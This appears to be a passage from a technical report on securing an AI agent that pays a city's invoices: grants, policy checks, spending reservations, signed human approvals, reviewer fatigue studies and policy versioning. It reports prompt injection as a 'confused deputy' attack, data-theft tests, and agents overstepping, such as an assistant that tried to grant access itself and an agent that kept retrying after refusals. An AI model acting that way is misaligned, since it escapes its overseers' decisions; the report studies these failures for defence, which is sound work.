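Naming the grant also doesn't prevent text from misleading an agent that is acting under the correct grant. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft calls this "confused deputy 2.0", because a crafted input can redirect an agent without breaking any access rule. Surapani and colleagues likewise treat prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model reads, as a way for an outsider's content to use the user's authority. At each call, they would have the decision point check the record of who passed authority to whom together with the record of where the content behind the request came from.

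### AgentBound's three judgments

The grant is only one of the sets of rules that apply to a payment. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a system that makes three checks on each action before it happens. Delegated authorisation covers what the grant permits. The "behavioral constitution", signed by the owner, sets rules for how the agent should use that permission. The "site action contract" describes what the action does on the receiving system, including how risky it is and whether anyone can undo it. (The November survey discusses an unrelated system also called AgentBound.)

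Each judgment ends in permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict wins. If permit < review < deny, the rule is:

outcome = max(grant verdict, owner's verdict, site's verdict)

In the city, grant 17 is the authorisation, the payments policy plays the part of the owner's rules, and the payment system would supply the contract. On 18 November, the results might be:

| Request to an approved supplier | Grant | Policy 8 | Site contract | Outcome |
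|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,600 | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| $4,200 | Permit | Review | Permit | Review |
| $5,200 | Deny | Review | Permit | Deny |
| $2,600 by a transfer that the bank cannot recall | Permit | Permit | Review | Review |

Limits and duties also combine. If the grant allows $5,000 and the site allows $2,500, the lower limit applies. If two of the judgments each require an approval, the agent needs both.

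A later approval cannot authorize a request that the grant forbids. An officer who wants to pay the $5,200 invoice must pay it personally or sign a new grant. This restriction is sensible because a hurried click on an approval screen could otherwise widen the grant by accident. The drawback is that whoever writes the strictest policy controls the outcome. If the payment system's vendor marked every transfer "review", the officer would have to approve every bill, however carefully the city had written its own policy.

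Kaul and colleagues have specified a benchmark, AgentBound-Bench, but have not reported results from it. Each scenario would combine an action, a grant, a version of the owner's rules and a site contract with the verdict that should follow. The benchmark would measure the share of correct verdicts, the share of rule-breaking actions that get through, the share of receipts that verify, and the delay. They would run each scenario with the grant alone, with the grant and one of the other two judgments, and with all three, to measure what each adds. A perfect score would show that the engine applies its rules correctly, but not that an owner had written good rules, because the benchmark's designers derive the right answers from those same rules.

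### What the agent has already done

Each of these judgments covers a single action, but some harm results only from a combination of actions. An agent that may read confidential files and may send email can leak a file without exceeding either permission. The November survey describes several ways to check a request against earlier events, such as searching a graph of interactions for forbidden patterns or checking the order of events. All of them depend on the monitor having a record of every relevant step.

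*Bounded Agents*, one of the systems in the survey, checks the identity, scope, context, approval, evidence and declared purpose of every action. The scope check includes a list of forbidden combinations of actions. The full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data in a public test set. When the researcher removed one pair of actions from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. According to the survey, the guarantee assumes adequate restrictions and a system that admits actions one at a time.

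On a set of banking tasks, the checks lowered the agents' completion rate from 68.8% to 58.8% with simulated human approvals, and to 50.0% when the system refused anything that needed approval.

Bounded Agents also resets its history with each session, so an attacker can read a file in one session and send it in the next. For the city, split payments are a bigger concern than leaked files. If the roofing firm bills a $6,000 job as three $2,000 invoices, sent on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, each payment is below the $3,000 threshold. The grant's ceiling doesn't help because it applies to each invoice separately. A rule that adds up payments to one supplier over a week would send the second invoice to the officer, but only if the history is kept between sessions. The payment ledger is the natural place to keep that history.

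### The gap between check and use

Even a correct total can be out of date by the time the system uses it. On Tuesday 24 November, the agent has spent $38,000. The operator runs two copies of the agent, and they submit requests for $1,500 and $1,800 at almost the same time.

| Step | Request for $1,500 | Request for $1,800 | Ledger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $38,000 | | $38,000 |
| 2 | | Reads $38,000 | $38,000 |
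| 3 | $39,500 is within the limit, so it passes | | $38,000 |
| 4 | | $39,800 is within the limit, so it passes | $38,000 |
| 5 | Pays | | $39,500 |
| 6 | | Pays | $41,300 |

Each check was correct when the decision point made it, yet the city has exceeded its limit by $1,300. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. It can also happen with a single request, if a supplier's bank details change between the check and the payment or a new policy takes effect while the payment waits in a queue.

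Researchers have only begun to study the problem in AI agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, lists two papers on it. One of them, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), presents a benchmark of 66 realistic tasks and tests three countermeasures: rewriting the prompt, monitoring the checked data for changes, and fusing the tools that check and act. Together, the three cut the share of runs with the flaw from 12% to 8%. That isn't enough for payments, where the system can count the money itself.

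### Reserving the money and using a permission once

The remedy for the city's case is to make the check and the claim on the money one indivisible step. A request succeeds only if

spent + reserved + amount ≤ limit

and the system adds the amount to "reserved" before it looks at the next request. If the $1,500 request arrives first, the sum is $39,500 and the system reserves the money. For the $1,800 request, the sum is 38,000 + 1,500 + 1,800 = $41,300, so the system refuses it. *Agent libOS* (2026) distinguishes such a reservation from an ordinary preliminary check, which can reject a request that is too large but holds no money for one that fits.

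Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, combine reservation with a permission that works only once. They are executives of ChainIT, which sells identity and payment services, and the paper describes the company's design without testing it. Applied to the two requests, the sequence would be:

1. The system writes each proposed payment in one fixed form, including the payee, destination account, amount, currency and expiry time, and computes its hash.
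2. It checks authority, evidence and policy for that exact payment.
3. The reservation ledger takes the requests one at a time, reserves $1,500 and turns the other request away.
4. If a person must approve a payment, the system holds the reservation while it waits, then repeats its checks.
5. The system issues a credential for the $1,500 payment alone, valid for seconds or minutes and tied to the hash and the reservation.
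6. An adapter next to the bank rebuilds the hash from the instruction it is about to send, compares the two, uses up the credential and submits the payment.

The reservation protects the shared limit, and the hash detects changes to the payment. If someone alters the destination account after step 2, the hashes differ and the adapter refuses the payment. If the agent presents the same credential twice, the second attempt fails. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft describes a real system that signed the permission and the request separately, and an attacker attached a different request to a valid permission. The system's developers fixed the flaw with one signature over both documents.

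Other researchers have found evidence that reservation works. In a test in *Token Budgets*, three agents share a budget of 60 units and each needs to reserve 31. With a lock around the check and reservation, only the first agent's request fits. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed orders of up to $50,000, for an organisation willing to risk $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a day. When a price alert prompted all of them to buy, checks on each agent approved every order, and the total exceeded the organisation's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. A shared budget with reservations kept every run within the limit. With an emergency stop that acted on losses already incurred, the total ended at 1.03 times the limit when information was instant and 2.2 times when it was delayed.

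The shared budget also admitted only 14% of the legitimate orders that followed the alert. Its protection depended on realistic loss estimates, and when Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved them, 32% of runs exceeded the limit. The city's problem is easier because a $1,500 payment uses exactly $1,500 of the monthly limit.

### When a check cannot finish

Suppose the staff directory is down and the decision point cannot confirm that the finance officer is still in post. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft, most systems let the action proceed in such cases, but they should refuse it unless they have positive confirmation that it is authorised. Mandato refuses when it finds no grant, an expired grant, a signature it cannot verify or a tool it doesn't know. It also refuses when its information about withdrawn grants is older than a set limit. Bounded Agents refuses if it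 cannot reach the store where it records evidence, so that no payment goes out without a record.

An outright refusal is often excessive. Errico adds a separate answer, "defer", for cases where facts are missing or in conflict. The system suspends the action, keeps track of it and decides when it has more information. For an invoice due in ten days, deferring is clearly better than refusing, because a refusal might lead the agent to drop the bill or look for another way to pay it.

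If the $1,500 payment times out without a reply from the bank, the money may or may not have left. Blackburn and colleagues require the system to ask the bank about the original payment before it sends another, and Agent libOS charges the full reserved amount if it has no better measurement. In the meantime, the $1,500 stays reserved and the $1,800 request stays blocked, which is inconvenient but keeps the city within its limit. Ordinary software repeats a request with the same identifier, so the bank can recognise a duplicate. The November survey points out that an AI agent may instead respond to a timeout by changing the amount, splitting the payment or switching tools, which makes the new request look like a different one. The city should build the identifier from the supplier and invoice numbers, which don't change when the agent changes its plan.

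Refusing by default also lets an attacker stop the city's payments by knocking out the staff directory or the log. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft allows some exceptions, such as emergency access, safety-critical systems and cases where refusing would do more harm than carrying on. Someone must design and justify each one in advance. For example, an agent that has shut a water main for a repair may need to reopen it even if the policy server is unreachable. A payment agent rarely needs such an exception. If a contractor demands a deposit on a Sunday to fix a burst pipe, the finance officer can make the payment instead of the agent, and the agent's checks can stay as they are.

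### Permitted but unwanted payments

An action can pass every check and still be one that nobody wanted. One example is the $2,800 bill that a supplier sends under two invoice numbers. If an employee signed for the same delivery twice, even the delivery records would support both copies. Mandato's paper acknowledges that "a permitted call can still be a bad idea". In the Bounded Agents tests, the same test set that included attempts to steal data also contained 510 attempts to cause harm directly. Of these, 60.4% succeeded despite the checks, because each used a single action within the agent's permissions.

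One response is to write more specific rules. A check for two bills from one supplier with the same amount in the same month would catch the duplicate. Bounded Agents takes a broader approach, in which whoever starts a session declares its purpose and the resources and types of action it should involve. In tests that forced the model to attempt an attack, this cut the success rate of destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of manipulative ones, such as changing a scheduled payment, from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used the same type of action as the legitimate task.

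Errico proposes comparing each action with the user's original request and everything the agent has done since. In his example, a user asks for a summary of quarterly sales for the company's leadership, and the agent reads customer records and then tries to email an outside address. Policy allows both actions, but the second doesn't fit the request, so the system blocks it. He also suggests scoring how far an action has drifted from the request. The comparison works best when the request is specific. The payment agent's standing instruction is to pay suppliers, and paying a duplicate bill fits that instruction. Any score of similarity in meaning is also an estimate, whereas comparing an amount with a ceiling gives a definite answer, so it seems safer to use such a score to refer a payment to a person for review than to approve one.

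Blackburn and colleagues also note that their design leaves open the risk that someone deceives a properly authorised person about an invoice. If a fraudster persuades a city employee to sign for work that nobody did, every record in the authority context will support the payment. The limits of $5,000 a payment and $40,000 a month would then be the main protection, so there is good reason to base them on what the city could afford to lose.

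## When the agent must ask a person

On Tuesday 3 November 2026, the payment agent asks to pay a paving contractor $4,800. The request is within the grant, but policy 7 requires the finance officer's approval above $4,500, so the decision point returns "ask a person". The officer's approval offers little protection if the payment changes afterwards, or if the officer gives it without checking the request.

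### Choosing what goes back to the officer

An amount threshold is easy to check, but a fraudster on the approved supplier list can stay below it by splitting charges across several bills. Nine bills for $4,400 each total $39,600, which is within the monthly limit, and the officer sees none of them.

Blackburn and colleagues therefore list several events that should make the agent ask a person before paying: a new payee, a changed destination account, a larger amount, an irreversible payment method, or a material change in the evidence. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an Internet-Draft from the vendor EMILIA Protocol, adds the agent's own uncertainty as another reason to ask. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, supports judging each action by whether it can be undone, since two actions of the same type can carry very different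 risks.

For the city, the rules might work like this:

| Request on 3 November | Result |
|---|---|
| $2,600 to a supplier the city has paid before | The agent pays |
| $4,800 to the same supplier | The officer decides |
| $900, the first payment to a newly approved supplier | The officer decides |
| $900 to a supplier whose bank account changed last week | The officer decides, after someone phones the supplier on a number the city already had |
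| $2,600 by a transfer that the bank cannot recall | The officer decides |
| $5,200 to any supplier | Refused, because it exceeds the grant |

Policy 7 contains only the amount rule, so the city would have to add the others. The decision point can check all of them against the city's records, but only the agent can report its own uncertainty. Schrock lets the agent give the approver a reason of up to 280 characters, but treats it as an unverified claim. A manipulated agent could write "the director has already agreed", so the approval screen should label the reason as the agent's own.

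*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes similar rules in a working system for running scientific workflows. The system's agents can read records and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before submitting a workflow or writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a changed settings file could alter an agent's own permissions. The city's supplier list and policy store need the same protection. The grant already bars the agent from changing supplier records, and the agent should not be able to change the policy store either.

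### Approving one exact payment

Suppose the officer approves the $4,800 payment at 10:06. At 10:09 a colleague changes the contractor's bank account in the supplier list after receiving an email that appears to come from the contractor. At 10:10 the payment system builds the bank instruction using the account in the list, so the money is about to go to an account the officer never saw.

If the city's records say only that the officer approved invoice 2291, nothing stops the payment. Schrock ties the approval to the payment itself. In simplified form:

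a = H(payment)
c = H(a ‖ policy hash ‖ approver ‖ random number ‖ expiry time)
approval = Sign(officer's key, c)

Here "payment" means the full payment in one fixed form, and the system recomputes *a* just before paying, as in Blackburn and colleagues' design. The hashes below are invented.

| | Approved at 10:06 | About to go out at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 2291 | 2291 |
| Amount | $4,800.00 | $4,800.00 |
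| Account | Ends in 4471 | Ends in 9035 |
| Hash a | 7c1e… | e05a… |

The hashes differ, so the officer's signature does not cover the new payment and the system must stop. The random number works only once, so no one can reuse the approval for a second $4,800 payment. Because the signature also covers the policy hash, an approval given under one version of the policy does not count under another.

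This works only if the fixed form includes the account. If it identifies the contractor by supplier number alone, both versions produce the same hash and the fraudster gets paid. The hash check also protects only against changes made after the approval. If the colleague had changed the account at 9:50, the officer would have approved the fraudster's account and every hash would have matched. The phone call and the rule about changed accounts are there for that case.

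Blackburn and colleagues require a new decision and approval after any material change. The new request should show the officer which field changed, because a request that only repeats "pay $4,800 to the paving contractor" will look like a glitch, and the officer may well approve it again.

### Proving that a person approved

In many organisations, people give approval by clicking a button in a workflow tool. Schrock objects that the click leaves only an entry in a database that the tool's operator can edit. The agent may also be able to click the button. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by the product leader Vivek Vuppala, describes a test of an assistant built to file access requests. When a tester mentioned a deadline and an absent owner, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. Vuppala accepts a signed-in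 session as proof for routine requests, but for riskier ones he wants something the agent cannot produce, such as a passkey tap.

Schrock's draft uses a passkey to sign c. The officer's device must first check a fingerprint, face or PIN, and neither the agent nor the operator holds the key. If the operator holds the key instead, Schrock requires the receipt to record this and advises treating the receipt as the operator's own claim. The draft also allows a policy to require several approvers, each signing for the same payment, which would suit a city whose council wants two signatures on every payment.

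The remaining weakness, as with signing a grant, is that the screen may show something other than what the officer signs. Schrock calls this the most serious risk in the protocol and requires the software to build the display from the same data it hashes. For the largest payments, the amount and payee must also appear on a second screen that the operator does not control, such as a message from the bank to the officer's phone.

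Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes giving the agent its own counterpart to a passkey. A separate program keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware and signs the agent's requests to services. Each signature covers two flags. "mb" means the agent is acting within its mandate, Ganesan's term for a signed grant, and "ha" means a human approved this specific action. A $2,600 payment would carry only mb, while the $4,800 payment would carry both flags and the officer's passkey signature over the same record. The program would refuse to sign for a payment outside the mandate.

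Keeping the flags separate is useful because an ordinary log entry reading "approved" could mean that a rule allowed the payment or that a person looked at it. With the flags, the bank could require ha for large transfers, and an auditor could count the payments that relied on the grant alone. Ganesan published the design in November 2026 and has not yet built a full version.

| Proof | What remains afterwards | Main weakness | Status |
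|---|---|---|---|
| Click in a signed-in session | An entry in the operator's database | The operator can edit it, and the agent may reach the button | Common |
| Passkey signature over the payment's hash | A signature that outsiders can check | A dishonest screen | Vendor's Internet-Draft |
| Agent Authenticator | The agent's signature with both flags, plus the officer's signature | A dishonest screen, or an administrator on the agent's computer | Design only |

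The city could start with passkey signatures for payments above the threshold and leave the agent's flags until somebody has built and tested them.

### Refusals and one-action receipts

To let the agent pay the $5,200 invoice, the officer has to sign a new grant, which can cover as little as that one payment. Nelson calls a grant for a single action a Micro-Receipt. When the decision point refuses an action as out of scope, the agent may pause and ask the user for a receipt covering only that action. The new receipt must cite the original and be in the append-only log before the agent tries again. The original grant doesn't change, so the decision point will refuse the next $5,200 invoice too.

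If the new receipt cites the original in the draft's "parentReceiptId" field, the verifier will treat it as a helper's receipt and reject it, because a helper's actions must all fall within the parent's scope. The city could put the reference in the signed metadata instead. Nelson describes the replay check as blocking simultaneous use of a receipt, but it is unclear whether the check also blocks later reuse, so the payment system should cancel a one-action receipt as soon as it has been used.

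Blackburn and colleagues add that an approval cannot make up for missing authority. If the council lets software pay at most $5,000 at a time, the officer cannot use a one-action receipt to let it pay $5,200, even though the officer could personally approve that amount. An officer who signs several one-action receipts a month for the same supplier should reconsider the grant, because the exceptions have become routine.

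A refusal by the officer also needs to last. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, but the agent kept trying another way. Schrock has the officer sign refusals as well as approvals, and a refused request can never go through. But the agent can submit a new request, with a new random number, for the same invoice. The city should therefore record the refusal against the invoice number and keep it until a person lifts it.

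### How often people catch a bad request

In its August post, NIST compares consent fatigue to "MFA bombing", in which an attacker sends login prompts to someone's phone until the person approves one. NIST warns that when agents ask too often, people learn to click "allow" by reflex, and their approvals then provide little evidence of who is accountable. The post gives no measurements, but several 2026 studies do.

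The largest study is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts in the company's coding agent. 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

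Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the testers may have been careless because their own projects were not at risk. The drop during sessions is harder to dismiss, and it is the pattern NIST warned about. Anthropic also reports that its users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weaker evidence because most of those prompts were probably for harmless commands.

People did better in a preregistered experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions.

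| How participants gave permission | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Approved only what an automated reviewer passed to them | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set their own standing rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Participants who wrote rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, and they chose "ask" 81% of the time. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. This suggests that "ask" is not a safeguard in itself, because it only postpones the decision. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is slightly less reliable than a fully randomised one.

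Yan's participants may have done better than Anthropic's testers because supervising was their whole task and the prompts described each action in plain language. The tests also differed in what counted as a bad request, so the gap between 59.6% and 13.6% does not measure the effect of clearer prompts. Other evidence suggests that a prompt's content matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear. For example, a prompt might show the command to run a script but not what the script would do.

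In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made a test fail, but often missed faults that passed the tests, while remaining confident in their judgment. A duplicate invoice is similarly easy to miss because the amount is plausible, the supplier is familiar and no warning appears on the screen.

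Experience and knowledge of the risks may not do much to make people review an agent's actions more closely before approving them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who did not. These figures are self-reported. Heavy users may also hear about more incidents, although the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents.

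### More prompts or fewer

The argument for asking often is that people can't stop a payment they never see. In Yan's experiment, people who were asked to approve every action blocked the most unrequested ones, and cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people more careful. But 18 prompts in about 11 minutes is a short test of fatigue, and it may not show how a finance officer would respond to prompts over a full year.

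The argument for asking rarely is that attention runs out. Let q₁ be the share of bad payments the officer catches when every payment needs approval, and q₂ the share the officer catches among those that arrive when only some do. If the city's rules send the officer a share s of the bad payments, asking selectively catches more when:

s × q₂ > q₁

With Anthropic's rates of 17% for fresh reviewers and 5% for tired ones, s must exceed about 29%. This is only a rough guide, because those rates come from programmers. Rules about new payees and changed accounts could plausibly cover that share of fraud, because a fraudster usually needs to send the money somewhere new. They would miss duplicate bills, which need a separate automatic check.

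On balance, the city should ask selectively and make each request informative. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect the exact changes in code were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action. For a payment, the equivalent is a screen showing the account, the date it last changed, the signed delivery record and any other recent bill for the same amount. But even fresh reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, so a person's approval should supplement the grant's limits and never replace them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

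### Approving a plan in advance

Approving a group of actions together also reduces prompts. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one remedy for fatigue, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that replace step-by-step prompts with one decision on a plan. The coding agent Devin asks for approval first of its plan and then of the finished code. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users could also add, rewrite or split the steps before the agent began.

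People seem to read plans. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how many harmful plans they catch.

For the city, a plan could be a Friday list of the week's payments that need approval. Blackburn and colleagues accept a batch approval only if it covers each exact payment, so the officer's signature should cover a list of hashes:

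approval = Sign(officer's key, H(a₁ ‖ a₂ ‖ … ‖ a₁₂))

If one supplier's account then changes, that payment no longer matches the list and goes back to the officer, while the other 11 go ahead. But if the officer approves "pay this week's invoices" before the invoices arrive, no payments exist to hash, so the approval is really a new grant and needs limits like any other.

Batching payments is meant to keep the officer from approving them without checking, but the officer can fall into the same habit with batches. The list should therefore put new payees, changed accounts and unusual amounts at the top, and the officer should be able to remove one payment without rejecting the rest.

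The city can also test its own officer, much as Anthropic tested its paid workers. Schrock suggests drills in which the request contains a deliberate mismatch, run with the approvers' consent. Once a month, the city could add a fake invoice with the wrong bank account to the list, block it from reaching the bank, and record whether the officer refuses it. Twelve results a year would be enough to spot an officer who approves nearly everything, but not to tell a 60% catch rate from an 80% one.

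## Recording which policy was in force

When the finance officer approves a payment with a passkey, the signature covers a hash of the payments policy as well as the payment. The hash is useful only if the city can later produce the policy text it was computed from. By November 2027 the city may be using policy 11, with an approval threshold of $4,900. Anyone who checked a $4,200 payment from 16 November 2026 against policy 11 would wrongly conclude that the agent could have made it alone. Policy 8 was in force that day and required the officer's approval.

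The system therefore has to record the policy version when it decides. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorising agents locally, copies the policy's hash into the signed receipt from an entry written before the action, "never re-derived from the current policy file". Otherwise, a receipt issued on Monday for a payment made the previous Friday could carry the hash of Monday's policy.

### A number, a hash and a signed copy

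| What the city keeps | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | Which label the system used | Whether someone changed the text behind the label |
| Hash of the policy text | Whether a given text matches, character for character | What the rules were, if nobody kept the text |
| Hash and a signed, stored copy | The rules themselves, and which key signed them | When they applied, and whether the decision point loaded them |

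Suppose an administrator finds that the file for policy 7 has a threshold of $4,600 instead of $4,500, and corrects it without changing the policy number. Receipts from before and after the correction all read "policy 7", so nobody can tell from a receipt which threshold the system applied to a $4,550 payment. If each receipt also includes a hash of the policy file, receipts issued after the correction will have a different hash from earlier ones.

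Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, combine the number and the text in one identifier:

policy identifier = H(policy text ‖ version number)

If the city later readopts the text of policy 7 as policy 9, the two versions get different identifiers.

A policy also tends to exist in two forms, the English text the city adopted and the rules the decision point runs. Only the hash of the rules proves what the software applied. Translating between the two forms is error-prone, so the city should store both under one signature.

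Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source decision point that runs rules written in Rego, loads its policies in packages called bundles. According to Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*, a bundle's "revision" can be any string, such as an identifier from the version-control system Git. A signed bundle lists the hash of every file, including the one that holds the revision, so the signature ties the revision to the rules. The list also includes data files, which matters if the city keeps the $4,500 figure in a different file from the rule that uses it.

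The software checks signatures only if an administrator configures it to, and it accepts only one signature per bundle. It still supports MD5 and SHA-1, older hash functions for which researchers have constructed different files with the same hash. The city should require signatures and choose SHA-256.

### Four times for one policy

A signed copy does not establish when the rules applied. For policy 8, the city needs evidence of four events (the adoption and arrival times here are invented):

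| Event | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The city adopts policy 8 | Thursday 5 November, 14:00 | The signed policy and its log entry |
| Policy 8 takes effect | Sunday 15 November, 00:00 | The date in the policy's text |
| Policy 8 reaches the decision point | 15 November, 00:00:14 | The decision point's status report |
| The decision point first uses it | 15 November, 00:03 | The decision log |

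The effective time needs a time zone, as the grant's dates do. If the time zone is missing and a program reads the effective time as universal time, a city on US Eastern time will switch to policy 8 at 7 pm on 14 November.

Open Policy Agent enforces a new bundle as soon as the bundle loads. If the city publishes policy 8 on the day of adoption, the officer will start getting extra approval requests ten days early. The city could wait and publish at midnight, but each copy of the software fetches updates at intervals (10 to 20 seconds in the documentation's example). Two copies could therefore briefly apply different policies.

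A single bundle can also hold both policies, with a rule that picks between them by date. All copies then switch together if their clocks agree. But the bundle's revision no longer identifies the policy, so the log must also record which rule applied. Open Policy Agent can record this if the policy's author gives each rule an identifier.

A new policy can also take effect late. If a bundle fails its signature check, Open Policy Agent keeps using the old one and reports the failure. Policy 7 could then govern the agent for days after the city had replaced it. Open Policy Agent's status reports include the active revision and the times of the last successful download and activation, so an administrator who reads them can spot the problem. The city's records should allow a comparison of the version the decision point used with the version that should have applied.

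Backdating causes a similar mismatch. If the city adopts a policy on 20 November "with effect from 15 November", decisions made between those dates could not have followed it. The adoption time is the only one of the four that shows this.

### What a decision log records

Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes the entry that the software can write for each decision. A shortened entry for the payment on 13 November might look like this, with invented names and values inside "input":

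```
{
  "decision_id": "4ca636c1-...",
  "labels": {"id": "1780d507-...", "version": "v1.19.0"},
  "bundles": {"payments": {"revision": "policy-7"}},
  "path": "payments/decision",
  "input": {
    "grant": "17",
    "invoice": "2304",
    "amount": "4200.00",
    "paidThisMonth": "18900.00",
    "approvals": []
  },
  "result": "allow",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-13T15:20:00Z"
}
```

The revision is the one that was active when the software made the decision. The labels identify which copy of the software made the decision and which release that copy was running. The software also returns the decision identifier with its answer, so the enforcement point can put the identifier in the action receipt.

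The log can have gaps. Administrators can write rules that drop certain decisions, or limit the number of entries per second, in which case the software discards any entries over the limit. They can also erase sensitive fields, but the entry then lists the missing fields. The software uploads entries in batches, so a payment may go out before its entry reaches the city's log server. The city should exempt payment decisions from dropping and rate limits, and write the decision identifier and the revision into the receipt immediately.

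### A payment that crosses midnight

At 23:58 on Saturday 14 November, the agent proposes to pay a $4,200 invoice. Policy 7 lets it pay alone, so the decision point returns "allow". The payment then waits in a queue for the bank until 00:03 on Sunday, when policy 8 is in force and requires the officer's approval.

| Rule | Policy applied | What happens at 00:03 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the version at proposal | 7 | The system pays |
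| Check again at execution | 8 | The system holds the payment and asks the officer |
| Transition rule: payments already allowed may go out until 00:15 | 7 | The system pays, but at 00:20 it would have asked the officer |

Fixing the version at proposal is predictable, and a long task does not fail halfway because someone publishes a new policy. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends recording the version a user approved so that later checks enforce the same policy. That protects users against restrictions getting lost between components, but the city replaced policy 7 on purpose, and if it lowered the threshold because of a fraud, it would want the new rule to cover payments already in the queue. A manipulated agent could also submit many proposals just before midnight so that they are checked under the old policy.

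In AgentBound, Kaul and colleagues limit this problem by giving an agent a short-lived permission for each cycle of work, which contains the hash of the latest policy. The permission for a cycle that began at 23:58 would contain the hash of policy 7, and the permission for the next cycle would contain the hash of policy 8. The engine also looks up the active version at each request, and Kaul and colleagues don't specify which version applies if the policy changes during a cycle.

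The argument for checking again is that the agent should follow the city's current rules. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the policy version at execution to be exactly the one used for the decision. If the versions differ, the old "allow" can't be used, even if the new policy is provably no more permissive. The system then evaluates the payment again rather than automatically refusing it, which in this case means asking the officer.

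Wu and colleagues also require the policy check and the payment to happen as one step, since the policy could otherwise change between them. A database can do this with an instruction that succeeds only if version 7 is still active. Their test implementation for financial transfers gave the specified result in 34 fixed cases and in 15 checks of conditions such as expiry and altered inputs. They present this as evidence that the specification can run, not that it is ready for production.

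Requiring an exact match forces a new check even after an unrelated edit, such as a correction to the travel expense rules. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a more selective system, which keeps one counter for changes to an agent's authority and an optional second one for changes to the facts supporting a decision. The system checks the second counter at execution only if the action depends on those facts being current. For the city, an exact match is simpler, since repeating a rule check takes a fraction of a second. The main drawbacks are that it takes up the officer's time and that a payment may have to wait until Monday.

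Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, tested what AI agents do when a policy changes during a task. In half of 240 runs, the new policy authorised the action the task required.

| What the system did | Wrong actions | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Used the old policy | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| Had the agents reread the current policy | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
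| Had them reread it, then checked the version in software | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

The first row follows largely from the design, because the new policy reversed the old one. The software check stopped the one remaining error but also blocked 37 legitimate actions, apparently because the agents' proposals did not identify the policy version and its sources correctly. In a separate test, the system rejected outdated proposals and gave the agents one chance to correct them, but none of the 120 authorised actions went through.

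Zhang and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may recover better. Even so, the city should have software attach the policy version to each request, and should rerun the decision on the original invoice rather than ask the agent to repair its proposal.

A transition rule lets the city decide in advance how to treat earlier approvals, based on the reason for the policy change. Policy 8 could, for example, accept approvals that the officer gave under policy 7 for another five days. Without that rule, the officer would have to approve a $4,800 payment twice if it was still in the queue at midnight, although both policies require the same approval. But someone has to write and test the rule, the decision point has to keep both policies available, and a fraudster could take advantage of a known grace period.

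Checking again at execution is the better default for payments, because the city can easily hold a payment but may not be able to recall one. It also fits the wording of policy 8, which covers any payment above $3,000 from midnight, and this payment goes out after midnight. Adding a transition rule for existing approvals would be sensible.

Whichever rule the city chooses, it should use one server clock, without a tolerance, to determine which policy applies, and record the policy version and time at both proposal and execution. Nelson recommends a tolerance of up to 300 seconds when software checks a grant's start and end times, to allow for small differences between clocks. If the city applied the same tolerance to policies, it could justify either version for this payment, because the gap from 23:58 to 00:03 is exactly 300 seconds.

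### Re-running a decision

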